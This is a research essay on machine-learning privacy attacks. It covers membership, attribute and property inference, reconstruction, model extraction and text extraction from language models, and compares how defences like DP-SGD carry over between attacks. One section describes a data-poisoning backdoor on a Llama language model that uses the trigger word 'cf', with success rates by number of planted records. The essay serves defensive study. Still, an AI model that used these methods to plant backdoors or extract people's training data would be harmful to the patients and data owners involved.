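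The intuition behind premise 3 is therefore sound when both attackers start with the same knowledge. A membership test supports a claim about reconstruction only if the simulated membership attacker knows as much as the reconstruction attacker the hospital is worried about. LiRA doesn't normally meet this condition, because testers train its shadow models on random samples of similar data, so the test averages over what the other training records might have been.

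A guarantee of low average membership advantage also doesn't rule out reconstruction by an attacker with no prior knowledge. Izzo and colleagues describe an algorithm that publishes each of its training records in full with a very small probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, an attacker looking for a particular patient's record will find it in about one run in a thousand, so his advantage is only 0.001. But if a hospital trains the algorithm on 10,000 patients' records, each run publishes about ten of them in full, and anyone can read them. Language models that occasionally repeat training text word for word leak data in a similar way.

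### Property inference

The published total also shows that a release can resist membership inference and still allow property inference. An attacker with no special knowledge can divide the total by 10,000 to get the share of the clinic's patients who have hepatitis C. With more patients, that share becomes a better estimate of the rate in the wider population, while membership inference becomes harder.

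The separation also holds in reverse, so neither test can replace the other. Suppose the hospital deletes the hepatitis C column from its dataset and publishes the rest. If the other columns contain no information about hepatitis C, nobody can use them to work out how common it is, but anyone who knows Daniel's remaining details can check whether he is in the dataset.

Property inference can help to expose an individual, so it matters that a membership test ignores statistics about the clinic, even if the hospital only set out to protect patients. The membership game compares members with other people from the same population, whereas Daniel's employer wants to tell the clinic's patients from everybody else.

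Izzo and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts blood pressure from several biomarkers. The developers trained it only on people with a certain chronic disease, and the relationship between the biomarkers and blood pressure is different in people without the disease. An attacker who has someone's measurements can check how well the model fits them. A good fit suggests that the person has the disease and so could have been in the training data, but the model would fit equally well for someone with the disease who had never taken part. Izzo and colleagues argue that any useful model would allow this inference, and that testers should therefore measure membership privacy against people from the same population.

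That is a reasonable way to find out what a model reveals about its training records, but it leaves the employer's question unanswered. Salem and colleagues analysed a game in which the training data come from one of several populations and the non-members come from another. They proved that the attacker's advantage is at most the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{mixed}} \le \mathrm{Adv}_{\text{membership}} + \mathrm{Adv}_{\text{property}}.$$

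The membership part is the largest advantage anyone has in telling members from non-members within one population. The property part is the largest advantage anyone has in inferring from the model which of two populations supplied the training data. If these are 0.05 and 0.60, the employer's advantage could be as high as 0.65. A tester who uses held-back clinic patients as her non-members measures only the membership part, but the harm that most worried the hospital, an employer discovering that Daniel has HIV, may come mainly from the property part.

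### One failed attack and all possible attacks

Even where a reduction exists, it does not apply directly to a test result, because resilience means that every possible membership attacker has a low advantage, and the tester has tried only one or a few.

Suppose LiRA has an advantage of 0.01 against the hospital's model, and someone then finds an attribute attack with an advantage of 0.20. These results are consistent with Yeom and colleagues' theorem, and they show that LiRA was too weak for this model. By the theorem's reduction, a membership attack that hides Daniel's hepatitis C entry and checks whether the attribute attack recovers it also has an advantage of 0.20. This membership attack can query the model with both possible entries and compare the results. LiRA queries the model only with Daniel's true record, so it can miss what the comparison reveals.

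Yeom and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, a training algorithm designed to leak membership. For each patient, it uses secret keys to compute several decoy records with made-up labels and adds them to the training data. Anyone who has the keys can recompute Daniel's decoys and check whether the model gives the expected labels. With ten decoys and two equally likely labels, a model trained without Daniel's record would match all ten only about once in 1,024 tries. On ordinary records, the model behaves much like any other. When Yeom and colleagues trained image classifiers this way, the attacker could recover membership whether or not the classifiers were overfitted, and the classifiers lost very little accuracy.

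A tester who ran LiRA on such a model could easily find nothing unusual, because LiRA would examine the model's prediction for Daniel's own record. An honest researcher would not plant decoys, but the example shows that a model can resist one membership inference attack and still be vulnerable to another.

The tester needs a proof to establish resilience. Running more attacks cannot establish it, because resilience also covers attacks she has not thought of. Salem and colleagues note that such proofs are rare and that the main examples rely on differential privacy.

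### The limit from differential privacy

Differential privacy corresponds to a game with a very powerful attacker, who chooses every training record except one and also chooses two candidates for the remaining one. The challenger flips a coin to pick a candidate, trains the model with it and gives the model to the attacker, who guesses which candidate it was.

If training satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, his advantage is at most

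$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

The formula follows from the definition. Let one candidate be the member, and let $t$ and $f$ be the attacker's true and false positive rates. As before, the definition requires $t \le e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$. It also applies to the models the attacker labels "non-member", so $1 - f \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - t) + \delta$. The attacker's advantage, $t - f$, is largest when both limits hold with equality. At that point $t = 1 - f$, so $f = (1-\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, and $t - f = 1 - 2f$ is the formula above.

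The table gives the limits when delta is negligible.

| Epsilon | Highest possible advantage | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 95.3% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% |

Yeom and colleagues had earlier proved a limit of $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, which is useless once epsilon exceeds about 0.7, because it is then above 1. Izzo and colleagues show that the newer formula cannot be improved in general, using an algorithm whose training set is a single yes/no answer. The algorithm publishes the true answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$ and the opposite answer otherwise. An attacker who assumes the published answer is true is right exactly as often as the newer formula allows.

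An ordinary membership attacker is a weaker version of this one, so the same limit applies to him, and therefore to attribute inference as Yeom and colleagues measure it. The limit holds for every patient, however unusual, unlike the average in the membership game, because the stronger attacker could choose the most exposed record he could think of.

Reconstruction is covered too, although the general reduction gives a rather weak limit. At an epsilon of 1, it allows an attacker who knows all the other records to recover the missing one up to about 73% of the time. When the record has many possible values, the definition itself gives a much better limit. Suppose the attacker's best guess without the model would be right with probability $\kappa$. Replacing Daniel's record with some fixed other record would leave the attacker with nothing better than that guess, and the replacement can change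 the probability of any outcome only by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus delta. The attacker therefore recovers the record exactly with probability at most

$$e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta.$$

If the best guess has a one in a million chance of being right and delta is negligible, the limit is about 2.7 in a million at an epsilon of 1, and about 0.3% at an epsilon of 8. A model trained with an epsilon of 8 has almost no guaranteed protection against membership inference, but an attacker still cannot expect to reconstruct a detailed record from it. The limit is of little use for an attribute with few possible values. If 70% of patients do not have hepatitis C, the limit $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$ is above 1 at an epsilon of 1.

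Property inference is the exception, because differential privacy limits the effect of one record, while a statistic about the clinic depends on thousands. Raising the share of women at the clinic by one percentage point would mean changing at least 100 of the 10,000 records. An epsilon of 1 for one record becomes an epsilon of 100 for 100 records, which gives practically no protection.

Salem and colleagues show this by adding noise to the published total. With an epsilon close to 1 and a delta of one in 100,000, the standard method typically changes the number of patients with hepatitis C by about five. That is enough to hide whether Daniel is one of them, but it changes the estimated share by only 0.05 percentage points, and by even less in larger datasets. They also cite experiments in which property inference remained a high risk for neural networks trained with DP-SGD. A hospital that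 wants to keep its statistics confidential needs another protection, such as restricting who can use the model.

The guarantee also holds only if the proof is correct and the program implements it correctly. Izzo and colleagues warn that implementation errors, including some caused by the limited precision of computer arithmetic, have invalidated claimed guarantees, and that testing a program for differential privacy is generally impractical. The checker should therefore ask how large epsilon is, how the researcher calculated it, and which software she used.

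### Turning a membership attack into reconstruction

Premise 3 concerns what follows when membership inference attacks fail. A theorem about what follows when an attack succeeds can help the checker judge how serious it is when a model fails the test, but it cannot make a pass more reassuring.

An attacker who can test whether a record was in the training data can try to reconstruct records by guessing. In Salem and colleagues' version, he tests one possible record chosen at random, which preserves only a tiny part of his advantage at membership inference. A record with 30 yes/no entries has more than a billion possible values, so he would keep less than a billionth of that advantage.

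Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, a preprint, let the attacker test every candidate on a list instead. Write $n$ for the number of training records and $\delta$ for the chance of failure that the attacker will tolerate. (This is a different delta from the one in differential privacy.) Their game works as follows:

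1. The attacker designs a family of data distributions. Chance selects one of them, and the attacker learns which.
2. He draws a list of $n^2/\delta$ candidate records from it.
3. The challenger draws all $n$ training records at random from this list and trains the model.
4. The attacker runs his membership test on every candidate and outputs those that it flags.

The list is long enough that the challenger is unlikely to draw the same candidate twice. If the test finds a share $q$ of the training records and has a false positive rate of about $\delta^2/n^2$, then with probability close to $1 - \delta$ the attacker outputs only real training records. The attacker recovers, on average, a number of records proportional to $nq$. The result holds for any training algorithm and any membership test that meets these conditions.

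With 1,000 training records and a delta of 0.1, and ignoring constants, the list has 10 million candidates, and the attack needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100 million, or 0.1 expected false flags over the whole list. At the 0.1% rate that testers usually report, the attacker would expect about 10,000 false flags. With LiRA's 8.4% success in the 2021 image experiment, he would correctly flag only 84 of the training records, so more than 99% of his output would be wrong. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100 million would also be impractical, since by the rule of three a tester would have to run the attack on about 300 million non-members without a single false flag.

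The assumptions are also far from the clinic's situation. Daniel's employer did not design the distribution of patients, and Daniel has no list of candidates certain to include every complete training record. An attacker with such a list would be picking the training records out of it, which is closer to membership inference on a huge scale than to recovering unknown records from a model.

Levi and Dagan go further for stochastic convex optimisation, a class of learning problems whose error surface is bowl-shaped, with no false low points. They replace the list with a manageable number of categories, each containing an enormous number of possible records, and use the model to work out one candidate per category. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact distribution in this case, because a large enough sample from it will do. They prove that for any algorithm that learns accurately from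 every distribution, there is at least one distribution on which an attacker can efficiently recover a constant share of the training records.

The theorem is a worst-case result. For 1,000 training records, its proof needs each record to have about $10^{24}$ features, ignoring constants and logarithms. The vulnerable distribution also depends on the algorithm. Levi and Dagan show that it must when there is far more training data than their theorem covers, over 100,000 times as much for the same accuracy. With that much data, a developer can take any one publicly known distribution and modify an algorithm to check whether its training data look as if they came from that distribution. If they do, the algorithm returns a model that the developer worked out in advance, which reveals nothing about the training records except that they passed the check. Otherwise it trains as before, so it remains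 accurate on every distribution. The theorem therefore rules out an algorithm that is both accurate and safe on all possible data, but it does not show that anyone can reconstruct patients' records from the hospital's classifier.

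## What happens to other attacks when a defence is added

The theorems about premise 3 cover every possible model, including artificial ones that nobody would train. Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether hardening an ordinary classifier so that membership inference fails also makes the other attacks fail. A tester runs several attacks on the same model, with and without the defence.

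Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *ML-Doctor*, tested four kinds of attack on 20 image classifiers, one for each combination of five network designs and four datasets: celebrity faces (CelebA), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), animals and vehicles (STL10), and faces labelled by race (UTKFace). All 20 were badly overfitted. They classified every training image correctly but only 52% to 92% of new ones. The experiments are old and did not include LiRA, but they allow a direct comparison because all four kinds of attack were run on the same models.

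- For membership inference, the attacker trained a classifier to recognise members from a shadow model's outputs. An attacker with the weights also used the loss and the gradients.
- For reconstruction, the attacker steered an image generator with the target's gradients, as in the attacks on face recognition models, and a separate classifier judged the results. This produces images typical of a category, which need not match any one training image.
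- For attribute inference, the attacker took the model's internal description of a photograph and used it to predict the person's sex or, on CelebA, both sex and age group.
- For model extraction, the attacker queried the target with other images and trained a copy on the answers. The measure of success is agreement, the share of new images that the copy and the original label in the same way.

### DP-SGD

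Liu and colleagues applied DP-SGD to their simplest network, with epsilon between about 5 and 10. They tried two noise settings on each dataset, and the table gives the results for the first. Each cell shows the figure without DP-SGD, then with it.

| Dataset | Membership inference | Reconstruction | Attribute inference | Extraction (agreement) | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.1% → 50.0% | 69.3% → 64.0% | 76.4% → 73.2% | 80.3% → 90.3% | 70.6% → 65.4% |
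| Fashion-MNIST | 58.0% → 50.0% | 58.6% → 52.0% | not tested | 93.2% → 92.8% | 90.3% → 83.0% |
| STL10 | 82.3% → 53.8% | 35.3% → 20.9% | not tested | 66.3% → 50.1% | 51.6% → 34.7% |
| UTKFace | 66.0% → 50.4% | 91.2% → 81.4% | 79.2% → 78.2% | 90.7% → 84.5% | 81.8% → 69.8% |

Membership inference fell to or near chance on all four datasets. At these values of epsilon, the mathematical guarantee would still allow a membership advantage of almost 1, so the result shows only that these attacks failed. LiRA might have found more leakage. But a checker who relied on this test would probably have passed all four models, even though most of the other attacks still worked.

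Attribute inference hardly changed, partly because Liu and colleagues measured it on people whose photographs were not in the training data. The attacker was using what the model had learned about faces in general, which DP-SGD is not designed to hide. The result is consistent with the theorem of Yeom and colleagues, which limits only the difference between the attacker's success on members and on non-members. The accuracy also does not show how much the model helped, since an attacker without the model could guess the most common group.

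Membership inference can be a poor predictor of attribute inference. In tests of two undefended models on UTKFace, membership inference was right 66.0% of the time against the simple network and 64.2% against VGG19, a larger one. Attribute inference was right 79.2% of the time against the simple network and 54.0% against VGG19. Someone who tested only membership inference would have judged the two models about equally risky. Across all their models, Liu and colleagues found no clear relation between the two attacks.

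Reconstruction became less successful, but this may be mainly because DP-SGD made the models worse. In relative terms, the reconstruction rate fell about as much as the model's accuracy. On CelebA, reconstruction fell by 8% and accuracy by 7%, and on STL10, reconstruction fell by 41% and accuracy by 33%. A model that recognises fewer ships gives the attacker less information about what a ship looks like. Liu and colleagues say that DP-SGD did not significantly damage the models' usefulness, but this is hard to accept for STL10 and UTKFace, where accuracy fell by 17 and 12 percentage points.

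### Models that are easier to copy

DP-SGD had no consistent effect on model extraction. Agreement between the copied model and the original fell on two datasets, barely changed on a third and rose by 10 percentage points on CelebA. The defence that stopped membership inference therefore made the CelebA model easier to copy.

Liu and colleagues had found a similar pattern before adding any defence. Across their 20 models, success at membership inference and success at extraction had a correlation of −0.82, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. They attribute this to overfitting. An overfitted model depends heavily on quirks of its training records, which an attacker without those records can't reproduce, so it is harder to imitate than a model that has learned only general patterns.

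Some of this correlation may come from the datasets. Models trained on STL10, which has the most varied images, were vulnerable to membership inference but hard to copy, while models trained on Fashion-MNIST were easy to copy but resisted membership inference. But the pattern also appeared within individual datasets. As Liu and colleagues increased training on UTKFace and CelebA from 10 to 100 passes through the data, membership inference worked better and extraction worked less well.

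Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report in *AMULET* that a well-trained CelebA classifier was not susceptible to LiRA. Yet copies of their CelebA classifiers agreed with the originals on about 95% of images, and an attribute inference attack reached a balanced accuracy of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the hospital's classifier passes the membership test because it generalises well, a competitor may be able to copy it cheaply.

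### DP-SGD and statistics about the dataset

The theory gives little reason to expect DP-SGD to prevent property inference, because the noise hides the influence of any single record, while property inference targets a statistic that depends on thousands. Experimental results are more mixed. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2024) surveys studies of how defences affect attacks they were not designed to stop. In the work it cites, DP-SGD made property inference less successful for an attacker who did not know how the model had been trained, but an attacker who knew the training settings could adapt and regain some of the lost success.

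A property inference attacker typically trains shadow models on datasets with different statistics, such as 30% and 50% women, and checks which group of shadow models the target model resembles. If the target was trained with DP-SGD and the shadow models were not, the target will differ from them for reasons unrelated to the share of women, which makes the comparison unreliable. Part of the apparent protection may therefore have come from testing with an attack not adapted to the defence.

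Reducing overfitting may make this attack easier. Duddu and colleagues found evidence that overfitted models leak less about the statistics of their training data, although nobody has explained why. If that holds for the hospital's classifier, following the standard advice to reduce overfitting as a defence against membership inference would slightly increase the risk that an outsider learns what share of the clinic's patients inject drugs.

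### DP-SGD and planted backdoors

Waheed and colleagues tested DP-SGD against a backdoor attack, in which someone adds training records that teach the model to give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs.

The target was Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model adapted to classify sentences as positive or negative. The attacker inserted a trigger, the meaningless word "cf", at a random place in some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those sentences a chosen label. The table shows how often the trigger then produced that label on test sentences, averaged over five runs.

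| Planted records | No defence | DP-SGD, epsilon 8 | DP-SGD, epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 planted records, DP-SGD almost eliminated an attack that otherwise worked nearly every time, but it made almost no difference with 3,367 records (5% of the training set). A tester who had tried only one of these numbers would have badly misjudged the defence. The noise DP-SGD adds reduced accuracy on normal sentences from about 96% to 94% at an epsilon of 8, and to between 88% and 90% at an epsilon of 1.

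Waheed and colleagues attribute this pattern to the way differential privacy weakens for groups, with epsilon growing in proportion to the number of records. Their explanation gets the direction right, but the guarantee can't explain why 67 planted records failed. At an epsilon of 1, the guarantee allows six planted records to make an outcome about 400 times as likely. For 67 records the multiplier is about $10^{29}$, which is effectively no limit. The results are also nearly the same at an epsilon of 8 as at 1, although the guarantee is far weaker at 8. Some other part of DP-SGD may account for most of the resistance. Waheed and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that credited gradient clipping alone, and another study in which private models were more vulnerable to planted data than ordinary ones.

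The experiment did not measure membership inference, but at an epsilon of 1 the theorem limits the advantage of any membership attack to 0.46. At the same epsilon, the backdoor with 3,367 records still worked 98.6% of the time. A hospital that accepts training records from outside organisations would therefore learn little about the danger of backdoors from a membership test.

ONION, a defence aimed at the trigger itself, did better. It deletes words that a language model rates as unlikely in context. By removing the trigger word "cf", it cut the attack's success to about 8% or less at every number of planted records tested, and it lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

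### Distillation

Knowledge distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the confidence scores of a larger one, and the owner then releases the smaller network. It has less room to store details of individual records, so Liu and colleagues thought it might resist every attack that relies on such details. They distilled VGG19 into a network with about half as many layers.

Distillation gave much weaker protection than DP-SGD. On STL10, the accuracy of a black-box membership attack fell from 68.2% to 61.6%. On UTKFace, the accuracy of the attack that used the weights and a shadow model fell only from 64.2% to about 62%.

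The results of the other attacks mostly changed by less than five percentage points, and some rose. On UTKFace, attribute inference rose from 54.0% to 55.4%. On STL10, agreement between the target and an extracted copy rose from 58.9% to 61.8%. Reconstruction fell from 57.3% to 44.7% on Fashion-MNIST but rose by four points on STL10. The models lost at most two percentage points of accuracy and sometimes became slightly more accurate. A hospital that wants protection with little loss of accuracy might still choose distillation, but it would have no reason to expect protection against attacks other than membership inference.

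### Training for fairness

A developer may also want a model's predictions not to depend on a patient's sex or race. Group fairness methods add this requirement to training. One of them, adversarial debiasing, trains a second network to infer the patient's group from the main model's prediction, and rewards the main model when the second network is wrong.

This resembles a defence against attribute inference, because an attacker who sees only the prediction has the same task as the second network. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof and experiments showing that one form of fairness, in which all groups receive the same distribution of predictions, reduces attribute inference. They also report that group fairness makes membership inference easier. To perform equally well for a small group, the model has to fit that group's few records more closely, so those records have more influence on it.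 (The evidence concerns a different form of fairness, which equalises the model's error rates across groups, and the effect may not be the same for other forms.)

A checker who relied on membership inference would therefore conclude that this defence made the model riskier, even if it protected patients from attribute inference. Conversely, if the researcher dropped the fairness requirement, the model could become more resistant to membership inference while patients' sex and race became easier to infer.

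Protection against attribute inference is also uneven. *DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) tested adversarial debiasing and another fairness method on five datasets, and found that the remaining risk varied greatly with group proportions. It also showed that earlier attacks could miss a leak when one group was small. Suppose that 10% of the clinic's patients belong to a minority. The attacker's classifier may give Daniel a 30% chance of belonging to it, three times the average. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the attack would miss Daniel and flag almost no one, and a tester might conclude that it had failed.

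Aalmoes and colleagues instead choose the cut-off using data for which the attacker knows the answers. One version picks the cut-off that best balances the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Their best attack outperformed earlier ones by up to 20% on average. The attack works even if the researcher removed sex and race from the training data, because other columns can carry the same information. An attacker who knows which fairness method the researcher used may do better, according to work that Duddu and colleagues cite.

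### Adversarial training and outlier removal

Adversarial training adds slightly altered inputs to the training data and is meant to stop attackers from fooling the model with such inputs. It can also increase membership leakage. Duddu and colleagues explain that the model has to fit both each training record and altered versions of it, so it behaves more differently on those records than on new ones. The effect is smaller with more training data and larger with a bigger model. In the studies they survey, adversarial training also made reconstruction and property inference easier.

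The effect of adversarial training on attribute inference is less clear. Waheed and colleagues tested four strengths of adversarial training on census records and face photographs. On the census records, the attack's balanced accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex, but they treat changes of less than five percentage points as insignificant. On the photographs, balanced accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4%, then fell to 67.8% at the strongest setting, with large variation between runs. They conclude that they can't tell whether adversarial training affects attribute inference.

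They also suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to extract, because on three of four datasets stronger training increased the agreement between the target and its copy. On the photographs, agreement rose from 88% to almost 100%. But the target's accuracy fell from 81% to 66% over the same range, and it may have been giving the same answer for most people, which any copy could learn.

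The comparison also lacks a proper starting point, because Waheed and colleagues do not report extraction of a model without adversarial training in that experiment. They did extract undefended models in a separate experiment on the same four datasets:

| Dataset | Agreement, undefended model (separate experiment) | Agreement, adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Census records | 99.1% | 95.3% to 98.3% |
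| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 92.9% | 92.4% to 96.2% |
| Faces (LFW) | 94.6% | 87.9% to 99.7% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 86.5% | 78.9% to 86.8% |

The two experiments may differ in ways that affect these figures. Even so, the figures don't support the claim that adversarial training generally makes a model easier to copy, because the undefended model was the easiest to copy on the census records.

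The separate experiment tested outlier removal, which developers use to get rid of planted or faulty records. Waheed and colleagues dropped the 10% to 40% of training records that contributed least to predictions on held-out data and retrained the model. The defence had little effect on extraction. At 40%, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had fallen from 83.7% to 70.5%, but a copy made by extraction still agreed with the model on 83.6% of images, compared with 86.5% before any records were removed.

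Removing outliers from the training data can make other records more exposed. If a model fails a membership inference test, a hospital might delete the records of the 20 most exposed patients and retrain it. Duddu and colleagues cite experiments in which other records then became exposed, because the model memorised those that were now the most unusual. They report the same effect for attribute inference. The hospital would therefore need to test every remaining patient's record again, including those that looked safe the first time.

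### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

Duddu and colleagues propose that two properties of a model explain most of these side effects. Overfitting describes the model as a whole, and they measure it as the difference between accuracy on training records and on new ones. Memorisation concerns a single record $z_i$, with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$. For a training procedure $A$ and a training set $S$, they measure it as

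$$\Pr_{f \sim A(S)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(S \setminus z_i)}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $f$ is the trained model and $S \setminus z_i$ is the training set without that record. If 90% of models trained with Daniel's record predict his outcome correctly, and 40% of those trained without it do, his memorisation score is 0.5.

In real models, similar accuracy on old and new patients usually occurs together with low dependence on any single training record, but a model can have one property without the other. If new patients differ from the clinic's old ones, the model may be inaccurate on them even though no single record had much effect on training. A model may also be equally accurate on old and new patients but give a few unusual training records, close to the boundary between two predictions, their answers only because it was trained on them.

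The framework then lists factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, and records how each factor relates to each attack. The table shows the relations that matter for privacy attacks and extraction. A blank cell means that Duddu and colleagues list no relation.

| When this increases | Membership inference | Attribute inference | Reconstruction | Property inference | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
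| Number of training records | Easier to resist | | | | |
| Number of rare categories | More successful | More successful | More successful | More successful | |
| Number of columns in each record | | | Less successful | | |
| Reliance on patterns that hold in other populations | Less successful | Less successful | | More successful | |
| Difference between outputs on training records and on others | More successful | | More successful | | |
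| Difference between models trained on datasets with different statistics | | | | More successful | |
| Difference between outputs for different groups of people | | More successful | More successful | | |
| Distance of training records from the line between predictions | Less successful | | | | |
| Size of the model | More successful | | | More successful | Less successful |

A developer can predict how a defence will affect other attacks by finding the factors that the defence and each attack have in common. If the defence increases a factor that helps an attack, that attack will probably work better. For example, adversarial training widens the difference between a model's outputs on training records and its outputs on other records, and membership inference exploits that difference.

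The factors often have opposite effects, and the developer then has to decide which one dominates. DP-SGD pushes a model towards patterns that hold in other populations, which should make property inference easier, but it also makes the model's outputs less distinctive, which should make property inference harder. Duddu and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the signals that attacks use directly. By that rule, the second factor should dominate and property inference should become harder. It did for an attacker who did not know the training settings, but not for one who did.

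The framework also treats the differences in the fifth and sixth rows of the table as a single factor. DP-SGD can make Daniel's record look like a non-member's without making a dataset with 30% women look like one with 50%, so a developer who treats the two differences as one could predict protection that does not exist.

### Two predictions

Duddu and colleagues say the framework agrees with most of the published results. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they built the framework from the same literature. Two predictions about untested combinations provide a better check, although they chose them partly because they already had the necessary code.

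They first predicted that fairness training would hinder reconstruction, because it makes predictions more alike across groups, and that this effect would fade as the number of columns grew. They tested this with a model that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacker saw only the model's prediction for a person and used a neural network to reconstruct that person's record. With ten columns, adversarial debiasing raised the reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95 and lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 78%. With 20 columns, the error was 0.93 with or without the defence, so both parts of the prediction held.

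The attacker had not used these people's records and the model had not trained on them, so the attack recovers what someone typed into the model rather than training data. The risk for the hospital would be that someone who intercepts a prediction could learn about the new patient it concerns. A membership test can't detect that risk, because the patient's record was never in the training data.

Second, they predicted that publishing explanations would help property inference. An explanation here lists how much each column influenced the model's prediction. The attacker saw only the explanations and tried to tell whether women made up 50% of the training data or some other share. For most shares, the attack was more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. When the alternative was 10% women, the attack's accuracy rose with the size of the model, from 48% to 70% for one explanation method,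 although the models themselves were about equally accurate. The attack's accuracy fell as the number of columns grew.

That shows that explanations contain information about the dataset, but not that publishing them adds to the risk. Duddu and colleagues did not compare the attack with one that used the model's ordinary predictions, so an attacker might have learned as much without the explanations.

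### When protection carries over

These experiments suggest judging premise 3 by the rule that protection against membership inference should extend to another attack if the defence weakens something both attacks exploit.

Yang and colleagues' filter fits the rule because it removes detail from the confidence scores that both attacks use. It reduced the accuracy of membership inference by up to 15% and, on a dataset of faces, raised the reconstruction error about fourfold, from 0.011 to 0.045.

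The same experiment shows how narrow this protection is. Yang and colleagues also tried the gap attack, which infers membership using only the label. On the face data, its accuracy was 61.36% without the filter and 61.34% with it. The filter barely affected this attack, although it protected against an attack with a different aim that used the same scores. They also report that earlier defences against membership inference did very little against reconstruction. Whether a defence works against an attack can therefore depend more on which model outputs the attack uses than on what type of attack it is.

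The rule also helps to explain why DP-SGD did so little against the reconstruction attack that Liu and colleagues ran. That attack uses the model to reconstruct a typical member of a category, and a good classifier has to learn what one looks like whether or not it has memorised any individual's record. An attack that tried to recover one patient's record would depend on that record's influence on the model, which DP-SGD does limit.

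Extraction doesn't fit so well. If overfitting makes a model hard to copy, a defence that reduces overfitting should make copying easier. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DP-SGD reduced overfitting but made copying clearly easier on only one of the four datasets. On STL10, agreement between the copy and the original fell by 16 percentage points. The two datasets where agreement fell were also those where DP-SGD reduced accuracy most, so the noise may have made the models' decisions too erratic to imitate. But lost accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because outlier removal lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 13 points and agreement by only 3.

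The known factors do not explain what happened to extraction, even in hindsight. So if the hospital wants to know how easily a company could copy its classifier, the tester has to query the finished model and train a copy.

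## Language models: membership tests and extracted text

In a language model, membership inference and reconstruction both start from the probability that the model gives to the words of a record. But the theory does not guarantee that a model resisting an ordinary membership test will also resist reconstruction, and real models can do well against one attack and badly against the other.

Suppose the hospital trains a language model on its clinic letters so that doctors can draft new ones faster. Daniel's employer types the opening of a letter about Daniel and hopes the model will continue with his test results. This is text extraction, which is different from model extraction.

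### How text can leak without a membership signal

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability that it will produce a passage $y_1, \ldots, y_\ell$ after a prompt $x$ is the product

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} \Pr[y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}].$$

These products are usually tiny. Even if every token has a 90% chance, the model generates a 50-token passage in full only about 0.5% of the time.

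Suppose that a paragraph of Daniel's letter has a 1% chance each time the employer tries. If the model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, the paragraph appears at least once in 100 independent attempts with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A membership test on the letter compares that 1% with what the chance would have been without the letter in the training data. Suppose a doctor pasted the same paragraph into several other letters, so that the chance without this one would be 0.9%. LiRA's scores for the two cases would then differ by only about 0.1. If the scores vary between trained models with a standard deviation of 0.5, LiRA would flag the letter in about 0.2% of the models trained on it, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This low detection rate correctly reflects how little difference the letter makes, but the employer would still have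 a 60% chance of success without the letter, compared with 63% with it.

The opposite can also happen, because a membership test needs a difference between two probabilities, while extraction needs one of them to be high enough.

| Chance per attempt, trained with the letter | Chance per attempt, trained without it | Membership test on the letter | Extraction in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | Finds almost nothing | 63% |
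| 1% | 1 in $10^{30}$ | Finds a clear signal | 63% |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 1 in $10^{30}$ | Finds a clear signal | Practically impossible |

The first row describes a lot of real text. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* found that adding copies of a record reduced LiRA's performance to chance. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers gave a language model with about a billion parameters the first 25 tokens of documents it had trained on and checked whether it produced the next 25. Many of the passages it completed were software licences and other boilerplate. Thousands of files can contain the same licence, so a membership test on one of those files would have little signal to detect.

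A model may even complete a passage after someone has deleted it from the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists examples, including a run of consecutive dates and a list of American presidents with their terms of office. Anyone could continue the dates, and the list of presidents appears in many other documents. Neither completion harms anyone's privacy, but a model could also complete a paragraph about Daniel after the deletion of one letter containing it, if the same paragraph had been pasted into other documents.

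Differential privacy leaves the same gap if the hospital applies it to single letters, because a paragraph that appears in 20 letters gets much weaker protection.

### Strong membership attacks on language models

Training even one copy of a large language model is expensive, so most testers avoid LiRA and use attacks that need no shadow models. These attacks often do no better than guessing. Some studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they compared text from before the model's training cut-off with text from after it, so an attack can succeed by telling old text from new.

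Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA properly, despite the large amount of computation it requires. They trained more than 4,000 models with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The training text came from C4, a large collection of web pages, and the largest experiments used about 100 million texts. They trained each model on a random half of the pool, so members and non-members came from the same source. Most attacks used 128 shadow models.

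In the main experiment, each model was trained on each text once, and the amount of text followed a standard rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
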